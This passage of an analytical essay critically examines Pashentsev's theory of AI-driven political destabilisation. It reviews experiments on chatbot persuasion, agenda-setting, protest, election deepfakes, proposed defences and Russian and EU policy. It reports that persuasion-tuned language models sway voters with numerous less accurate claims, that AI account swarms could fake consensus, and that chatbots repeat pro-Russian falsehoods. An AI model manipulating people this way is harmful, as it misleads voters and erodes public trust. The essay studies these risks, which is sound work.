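The written answers are in some ways more informative than the tallies. Vian Bakir and Andrew McStay, who study emotional AI (systems that try to detect and react to people's feelings), chose "noticeably" for 2021. They pointed to documented attempts to spread false and divisive stories during votes in Brazil, Nigeria, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States. They added that nobody had proved these efforts tipped an election, and that perhaps nobody ever would, because it is so hard to determine why people vote as they do. The American respondent, Matthew Crosston, did not fully accept the opening question, which asked for the most relevant threats. He thought malicious use of AI mainly exploits people's failure to judge information and context, and he would not rank it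 with physical weapons.

The second survey, in 2022, had 25 respondents from 12 countries. Pashentsev writes in his column on it that the results make it possible to trace changes in expert opinion since 2021, but he does not give the tallies. Even with the tallies, a comparison would need care, because different answers might reflect different respondents rather than a change in opinion.

An earlier 26-page publication, from June 2020, has almost the same title and could be mistaken for a third survey. Pashentsev coordinated it. One contribution was a two-page text by Raikov (2020), in *AI Threat Escalates*, so the publication was probably a collection of short signed opinions. Alexander Raikov also answered the 2021 questionnaire. Pashentsev calls the 2021 survey the first, which suggests that he does not count the 2020 collection as a survey. The three publications should not be pooled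 as independent samples.

A selected panel like this can show which dangers informed people have in mind and where they disagree, but finding out how the public responds to attempts to influence it requires observing the public directly.

### Can anyone shift a national agenda?

The best evidence on salience comes from an experiment with ordinary journalism. King, Schneer and White (2017), in *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas*, recruited 48 mostly small American news outlets. Small groups of outlets agreed to publish articles on a chosen policy area, such as immigration or climate, and the researchers randomly chose which of two weeks the articles would appear in. They then compared how much Americans discussed that area on Twitter in the two weeks. Because the timing was random, the difference could not come from editors following a subject the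 public had already taken up, which was a problem in the original agenda-setting study in Chapel Hill.

The articles increased discussion over the week by about 13,000 posts, or 63 percent of a normal day's volume. That is an average increase of roughly a tenth each day. This is a large effect for a handful of small outlets, and it supports Pashentsev's claim that a modest, coordinated effort can influence national discussion.

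The experiment supports him only partly. The outlets were real, and their readers had chosen them and presumably trusted them to some degree, whereas a new bot has no audience or reputation. The experiment also measured what people posted, which may differ from what they would call the country's most important problem. And a week with a tenth more talk about immigration is routine in a democracy. An attacker would have to produce a larger effect, or sustain a small one for months while other news competed with it.

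### How persuasive machines have become

Pashentsev has less reason to be cautious about persuasion. In 2024 he still listed credibility and emotional force as advantages that AI had not yet achieved. Large experiments published in 2025 suggest that his view on credibility was out of date.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 people in Britain each talk to one of 19 language models. The conversations covered 707 political issues, and the researchers varied the models' size, training and instructions. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51 percent more persuasive, and better instructions made them up to 27 percent more persuasive. The most persuasive combination moved people by about 16 points on a 100-point scale of agreement. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added little, which fits poorly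 with Pashentsev's emphasis on personal targeting. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, ran experiments before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. In the United States, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters toward her by about 4 points on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters toward him by about 1.5. The effect on opposing voters was larger in Canada and Poland, at around 10 points. Participants knew they were talking to an AI, so the chatbots did not need to pass as human to persuade them.

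In both studies the models persuaded mainly by offering many apparently factual claims. When Lin and colleagues stopped the chatbot from using facts and evidence, it became much less persuasive. So machines have become fairly credible, at least in conversation, but there is still little evidence that they have emotional force. The "synthetic information product" that works on people's moods therefore seems the wrong thing to fear, since a chatbot that offers a long list of half-true claims is cheaper and already exists.

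All these people had agreed to talk to a chatbot, usually for money, but an attacker has to find an audience first. Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to include that cost in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks of Large Language Model Chatbots in Democratic Societies*. In experiments with more than 10,000 people, they found chatbots about as persuasive as real campaign advertisements. They estimated that persuading one voter would cost 48 to 74 dollars with a chatbot and about 100 dollars by traditional methods, but they also judged the traditional methods much easier to expand. At those prices, AI would save a campaign a useful amount of money but would hardly transform campaigning.

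### From opinion to unrest

Even a campaign that persuades people may not bring them out to protest. The most useful study on this point is Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova's *Social Media and Protest Participation* (2020), which examined the 2011 protests in Russia and the spread of VK, the country's main social network. VK caught on earlier in cities that had sent more students to its founder's university in St. Petersburg while he was there. The researchers could therefore compare cities whose VK use differed for reasons that had little to do with local politics. A city with 10 percent more VK users was more likely to have a protest, and its protests were about 19 percent larger.

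The researchers concluded that VK increased unrest by making it easier for people who were already discontented to organize. It did not do so by turning people against the government, since support for the government was, if anything, higher where more people used the network.

The Russian result is a problem for Pashentsev's account, in which more attention to an issue makes people angrier and their anger leads to a crisis. If the result holds elsewhere, an attacker who wanted a protest would do better to help angry people find one another than to make more people angry. The result does fit his view that a society already in trouble is an easier target, since a network can only help people organize around discontent that already exists.

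### What happened in real elections

Sceptics can also point to the elections of 2024, which many commentators expected AI to disrupt. Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, found no intention to deceive in half of the cases they collected from around the world. Some were parodies, and in others campaigns used AI to translate a speech or improve a video, much as Tiwari's party had done. Most of the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, likewise concluded that AI manipulation had not had the effects people feared. They argue that producing false content was never the difficult part, because attention is scarce, most people see little of such material, and those who seek it out usually agree with it already.

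Pashentsev accepts that distrust of institutions also has older causes. In the BRICS report he cites 2023 Gallup polls in which only 8 percent of Americans expressed much confidence in Congress, and he attributes their fear of AI to this general loss of trust. He argues that people distrust the authorities and large companies that direct the technology, not the technology itself. He is probably right about much of this, but if so, both the distrust and the fear can be explained without a hidden campaign.

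One reply in his defence comes from Bakir and McStay, who argue that an attempt at manipulation can do harm even if it persuades nobody, because knowing about it may erode trust in an election result. They give the example of Trump's repeated false claims of fraud, which led to the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. The example supports their claim that suspicion can do harm, but Trump was a president with a huge audience and did not need AI to spread it.

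The other reply is that studies of past campaigns cannot show what newer systems might do slowly. Schroeder and colleagues (2026), in *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy*, describe groups of AI accounts that keep stable identities, remember earlier conversations and adjust to the people around them. Over months, such a group could enter many communities and give each the impression that a view was widely shared. This resembles Pashentsev's combined campaign more closely than any of his own examples. A search for identical posts would also miss it, since every account would write differently. However, the paper is a warning about a capability and does not measure an effect on any country.

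Surveys can miss small effects. One that reliably detects changes of two points would miss a change of half a point, and Yoon's victory shows that half a point may nearly decide a presidency. But this argument is much stronger for close elections than for the collapse of political order. To set a country's agenda for months, a campaign would have to change what very many people name as the most important problem, and pollsters regularly ask about that. If a platform then discovered the accounts responsible, researchers could compare people who had often seen their posts with similar people who had not.

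## What he recommends, and who is to be trusted with it

Pashentsev wants governments, researchers, schools and international bodies to share the work of defence, but he doubts that their measures can last without deeper social change. In the 2021 report, he calls separate political, legal and technical decisions a "palliative" that at best gains time and at worst hides a worsening situation. His remedy is a "socially oriented transformation of society", which would limit the economic and political power of antisocial groups as well as their use of AI. He does not explain how a country would carry this out. Most of his more specific proposals come from the 2019 article with Bazarkina, where they are precautions against terrorists.

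### What governments would do

Bazarkina and Pashentsev want governments to use forecasting programs widely so that they can relieve the causes of unrest in time. They have social and economic measures in mind, including long-term projects that bring people of different religions together. If this worked, it would remove the discontent that an attacker needs. It would also be expensive, because a government that foresaw protests over fuel would still have to pay to make fuel cheaper. A government short of money could instead use the forecast to arrest the organisers before the protests began.

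They also want to use AI to make anti-terrorist content more plentiful and more attractive than terrorist content. Some of it would deliberately shock people by showing atrocities in vivid sound and colour. This content would compete with bots that make a subject seem important by repeating it. But the government would then itself be flooding the public with emotional material, and constant pictures of massacres could keep terrorism at the top of the agenda, where terrorists want it. Their other suggestion, to explain the political and economic goals of terrorist groups in unstable regions, has less of this problem.

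In his 2024 article for the Russian International Affairs Council, Pashentsev adds "technological sovereignty", meaning a country's control over its own AI. He worries that attackers could adapt a model's content to a country's culture, age groups and professions. Domestic systems might deny foreign companies some of the data needed for this, but they would be expensive and would give the country's own government more power over what people see.

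He is much more reluctant to cut a country off from the global internet. In the 2021 report he accepts that this would protect people from most foreign psychological attacks, but thinks every nation would suffer enormous losses. He warns that governments may do it anyway if propaganda begins to coincide with large cyberattacks on infrastructure.

### Researchers, schools and international bodies

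Bazarkina and Pashentsev call for national and international research centres where technical specialists work with social scientists. The 2021 survey supports this, since only four of the 19 experts had a technical background and few of them mentioned AI as a defence. A mixed team would have a better chance of recognising a campaign that combined several tools before it led to a crisis, and could also test how those tools work together. *AI in Precision Persuasion*, from the NATO-accredited StratCom COE in Riga, describes a simulated campaign in which researchers sorted social media accounts by interest and used AI to write targeted content. Research centres are cheap compared with social reform, but one that depends on a foreign ministry for funding may find it hard to investigate that ministry's own campaigns.

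In the February 2019 talk on ALAI's site, Pashentsev proposed a United Nations expert group on general AI. He argued that people would start preparing at once if a signal from space showed that aliens might arrive in ten years, and that general AI deserves the same attention. The group would cost little, but it would not stop a present-day campaign of bots and forged videos. He later pointed to a joint Russian–US resolution on behaviour in cyberspace as proof that rival powers can cooperate. A UN committee adopted the resolution without a vote in November 2021, less than four months before Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

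He recommends that schools teach children to use AI responsibly and to develop their own thinking with its help. This training might make people slower to believe a forgery, but it would take years to reach most voters. His evidence is weaker than the idea. He cites a survey of 285 students in Pakistan and China that attributes 68.9 percent of human laziness to AI, a figure that a survey of students cannot establish.

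The experts in the 2021 survey proposed further measures but did not connect them to Pashentsev's chain of causes. The third column of the table is therefore an inference, as are most of the drawbacks.

| Expert | Proposal | Link it might break | Cost or drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vian Bakir and Andrew McStay | Software that finds false and hateful posts, with people involved in every decision | Repetition by bots | Whoever decides, a company or a government, could censor |
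| Pavel Karasev | Early detection of influence operations, then quick rebuttals and alternative narratives | Repetition, before the subject becomes prominent | A rebuttal also draws attention to the subject |
| Svetlana Gorokhova | Legal duties for AI developers before any harm occurs | Supply of tools | Criminals and foreign developers may ignore the law |
| Sergey Sebekin | Critical thinking, and hotlines and commissions between states | Belief in forgeries, and leaders' hasty reactions | Education is slow, and hotlines need some trust |
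| Marina Reshetnikova | International public organisations that monitor how AI is used | Abuse by governments | They might have no power to compel anyone |
| Robert Borkowski | A global report and congress, perhaps under the UN | None directly | Some states use these methods and would not want strict rules |

Sebekin's hotline may do the most good for the effort required. The most dangerous step in Pashentsev's account is leaders responding to a forged video before anyone has checked it, and two governments can discuss a video even if they agree on little else. Matthew Crosston was more pessimistic and called international cooperation "almost irrelevant", because malicious use happens far below the level at which treaties and sanctions work.

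Bakir and McStay also show how slowly public awareness grows. Online advertisements that only their targets can see became a public issue in Britain during the 2016 Brexit referendum. Three years later, only 44 percent of people in a national survey were very or fairly aware of them.

### Certifying public events

The 2019 article's most unusual proposal is a certificate for public events. Bazarkina and Pashentsev suggest it in response to a scenario in which terrorists choose a victim on social media. A chatbot that appears to share the victim's politics then invites the victim to a fake meeting, where the terrorists kidnap or kill whoever comes.

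Suppose a woman receives an invitation to a rally against a new motorway. Under the proposal, the security services would use AI to check whether the time, place, number of participants and identities of the organisers were real. If they were, the rally would have a virtual certificate, which she could look up before deciding whether to go. Technical specialists would protect the database from tampering.

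Bazarkina and Pashentsev do not name the body that would issue the certificate. The security services would do the checking, so the most likely issuer is either them or another state agency. The article gives no grounds for refusal, no deadline for a decision and no way to appeal.

If the certificate were compulsory, a refusal would amount to a ban. A voluntary certificate could have nearly the same effect, because people would suspect that any rally without one was a terrorist trap. An official who wanted a smaller crowd could delay the decision until after the rally. To get a certificate, the organisers would have to give their names to the security services, even if they were protesting against those services. People who gathered spontaneously after a scandal would have no time to apply.

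A case from Moscow shows how such powers can work together, although it involved a duty to notify the authorities rather than a certificate. In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a detained activist. The police found pictures of the protest online, apparently used facial recognition to identify and locate him, and detained him in the metro a week later. A court fined him for failing to notify the authorities of a demonstration. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Russia had violated his rights to privacy and free expression.

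Certification would also do little about agenda-setting. If bots had created the anger over the motorway, the rally would still have a real place, time and organisers, so it would qualify for a certificate. The scheme is useful only against fake events, and only if people believe the issuer. In his 2024 article, Pashentsev argues that technical checks for deepfakes will fail where people distrust the government and companies behind the checks. He was writing about the United States, but the same argument applies to certificates.

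Organisers could achieve the same purpose more safely by signing their announcements with a digital key. The woman could then confirm that the invitation came from her trade union, and no official would have to approve the rally.

### Safeguards that nobody enforces

Bazarkina and Pashentsev recognise that governments could abuse some of these tools. They recommend AI that tracks people's movements in dangerous areas or detects when someone leaves their everyday route. They say this monitoring should not be "active", so as not to infringe democratic rights and personal freedoms, "provided nothing threatens them". The exception removes much of the protection, since a security service can nearly always point to some threat. It is also unclear what inactive monitoring would be, because a system can detect that someone has left their usual route only if it has already recorded where they usually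 go.

Their other safeguard concerns perception management, meaning planned efforts to steer how people see events. They call it "completely unacceptable" to improve these methods for the benefit of corrupt elites. They consider such elites more dangerous behind a "democratic facade" than in an open dictatorship, presumably because the public is slower to notice them. This principle applies to every country, including Russia.

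However, the proposals do not make anyone responsible for deciding whether an elite is corrupt, so a corrupt elite would make that decision about itself. The article does not require a judge to approve the tracking or an outside auditor to inspect the state's messages. Some of the surveyed experts were more suspicious of governments. Reshetnikova thought many governments had used the pandemic to solve political problems at home. Bakir and McStay warned that states had answered online disinformation with arrests, internet shutdowns and laws that stifle dissent.

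### Who counts as antisocial

In principle, Pashentsev's antisocial actors can come from any country. His 2021 list includes criminals, corrupt officials, financial and commercial firms, the media, terrorists and neo-fascists. In July 2024 he and Vadim Kozyulin wrote a report on AI and geopolitics for the Diplomatic Academy of the Russian Foreign Ministry. Its list of those who might misuse virtual worlds also includes states, especially "reactionary" and aggressive regimes. Neither list includes criteria for who belongs on it.

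The states he accuses are mainly Western. In the Russia chapter of the 2024 BRICS report, Bazarkina and Pashentsev describe an active hybrid war against Russia by the United States and its allies. Two fake videos of Vladimir Putin in that chapter show how broadly they apply their categories:

- In 2020 the American campaign group RepresentUs made an advertisement in which a fake Putin suggested that Americans would destroy their democracy without his help. A notice at the end told viewers that the footage was not real.
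- In June 2023 some radio and television stations in Russian regions broadcast a fake Putin who announced mobilisation and martial law in three regions.

Bazarkina and Pashentsev place both videos at the highest level of threat. The martial-law broadcast was a serious attempt to deceive people during a war. The advertisement was satire openly presented as fake, and if it counts as an attack, almost any hostile caricature of a leader might too.

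Pashentsev and Kozyulin treat criticism of China in a similar way. At Davos in 2019, the financier George Soros called Xi Jinping the most dangerous enemy of those who believe in an open society, because of China's wealth and its strength in AI. Pashentsev and Kozyulin write that his accusation can be classed as a first-level threat, the kind that spreads a false image of AI. They also reject Western reports that China uses AI to persecute Uyghurs. They say that Chinese police use it to prevent crime regardless of a suspect's ethnicity, and that American surveillance is no less developed. But they do not show that Soros or the other critics deliberately distorted the facts. If no such evidence is required, a government could call its critics a security threat merely for objecting to how it uses AI.

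Pashentsev is more convincing about technology companies. He and Kozyulin object that very few private companies, mostly North American, control the most powerful AI systems. Many Western critics share this concern. His 2021 report also discusses Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent, so he does not blame only Americans. The report cites a survey by the public relations firm Edelman in which trust in technology companies fell from 77 percent in 2012 to 68 percent in 2021.

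He is less consistent about state control of these companies. In 2024 he objected that President Biden's executive order of October 2023 put leading American developers under strict government control. (President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.) Yet in 2021 he described how Roskomnadzor, Russia's communications regulator, could slow down foreign services and fine them for leaving up content that Russia considers illegal. He took such restrictions, in Russia and elsewhere, as a sign that the companies had neglected the public interest. He wrote that it would be "premature" to say whether the measures were balanced.

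### Russia's own record

Bazarkina and Pashentsev's chapter on Russia does not discuss any Russian influence campaign abroad. It mentions interference in the 2016 US election only as an accusation by American intelligence agencies. In his 2022 column, Pashentsev writes that Russia "has not been slow to respond" to Western AI in the war in Ukraine, but his examples are military projects and weapons.

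There is considerable evidence of such campaigns. In July 2024 the US Justice Department announced that it had disrupted a Russian network of 968 accounts on X. The operators used AI to invent users, many supposedly American, and promoted the Russian government's views through their accounts. According to the department, the man who organised the software's development had been a deputy editor-in-chief at RT. The invented users closely resemble the "fake people" that Bazarkina and Pashentsev warned about five years earlier.

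More recent work suggests that pro-Russian material can also reach people through chatbots. In March 2025 NewsGuard, an American company that rates news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated false claims from the pro-Russian Pravda network in 33 percent of its tests. Maxim Alyukov and colleagues later found disinformation in only about 5 percent of the answers they collected. They concluded that chatbots cite the network mainly when better sources on a subject are missing. The danger is real, but an ordinary user would probably see false claims less often than NewsGuard's figure suggests.

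Hybrid CoE's *Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Information Manipulation* (2026) examines how Russia and China have built AI into their manipulation of foreign audiences. It draws on published material and an expert workshop in September 2025. *Russia, AI and the Future of Disinformation Warfare*, from the London defence institute RUSI, instead analyses what state-affiliated and state-aligned Russian channels write about AI. This evidence depends less on Western governments' accusations, although those who write about AI do not necessarily use it for disinformation.

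Kohanets, in *Russia Scales Up Disinformation Operations with AI, New Report Shows*, writes that the EU's diplomatic service recorded 540 cases of foreign information manipulation in 2025, across roughly 10,500 channels and websites. Ukraine was the main target. The total covers all foreign manipulation, so despite the headline it does not show how many cases were Russian or how many involved AI.

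Most of these sources take a side. Hybrid CoE works for EU and NATO countries and writes about how liberal democracies should defend themselves. Kohanets writes for a Ukrainian outlet and takes the figures from a Ukrainian agency. Ukraine Crisis Media Center's *Artificial Intelligence in the Kremlin’s Information Warfare* relies partly on Microsoft, which reported that Russia, Iran and China were using more AI-generated content. Microsoft has helped Ukraine's government during the war. These loyalties are a reason to check the evidence rather than dismiss it, and the same applies to Pashentsev, whose academy belongs to the Russian Foreign Ministry.

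Russia also uses AI to watch its own population. Since 2023 a Roskomnadzor system called Oculus has searched online images and videos for banned content. In their chapter, Bazarkina and Pashentsev mention software that finds wanted people in crowds and on public transport, and a project to identify threats on social networks. They present this work as part of Russia's defence against malicious use of AI and do not ask who might be put on the wanted list. Event certification would give such systems the names of organisers and the expected size of each crowd.

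### The European alternative

European Union rules give more of the work to platforms, independent researchers and the media. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess risks to elections and public debate, share data with approved researchers and explain how they recommend content. The AI Act bans some manipulative uses of AI and requires people who publish deepfakes to disclose them. The disclosure rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission had proposed giving makers of existing systems more time to add machine-readable marks. The European Media Freedom Act, which has applied since August 2025, protects journalists' sources and the editorial independence of public broadcasters.

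Bakir and McStay supported the draft AI Act in 2021 because it placed obligations on those who build and use AI, so that citizens would not first have to prove harm. Pashentsev also wanted faster legislation, and in his 2022 column he complained that the Act had not yet passed its first reading in the European Parliament.

The European rules address different steps in the process he describes. Researchers with access to platform data could find out whether bots had pushed a subject up the agenda, evidence his own account lacks. A label shows how a video was made without requiring a ministry to judge whether its message is antisocial. But a hostile actor will not label a forgery, and enforcement is slow. The Commission opened a case against X in December 2023 and took two years to fine it 120 million euros, partly for not giving researchers access to public data.

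Besides relying on transparency, the EU banned RT and Sputnik from broadcasting in its member states in March 2022. This was a more drastic step than lowering search rankings, which Pashentsev calls a possible malicious use of AI. RT's French channel challenged the ban in the EU's General Court and lost, whereas under the 2019 proposal the organisers of a rally without a certificate would not know where to appeal.
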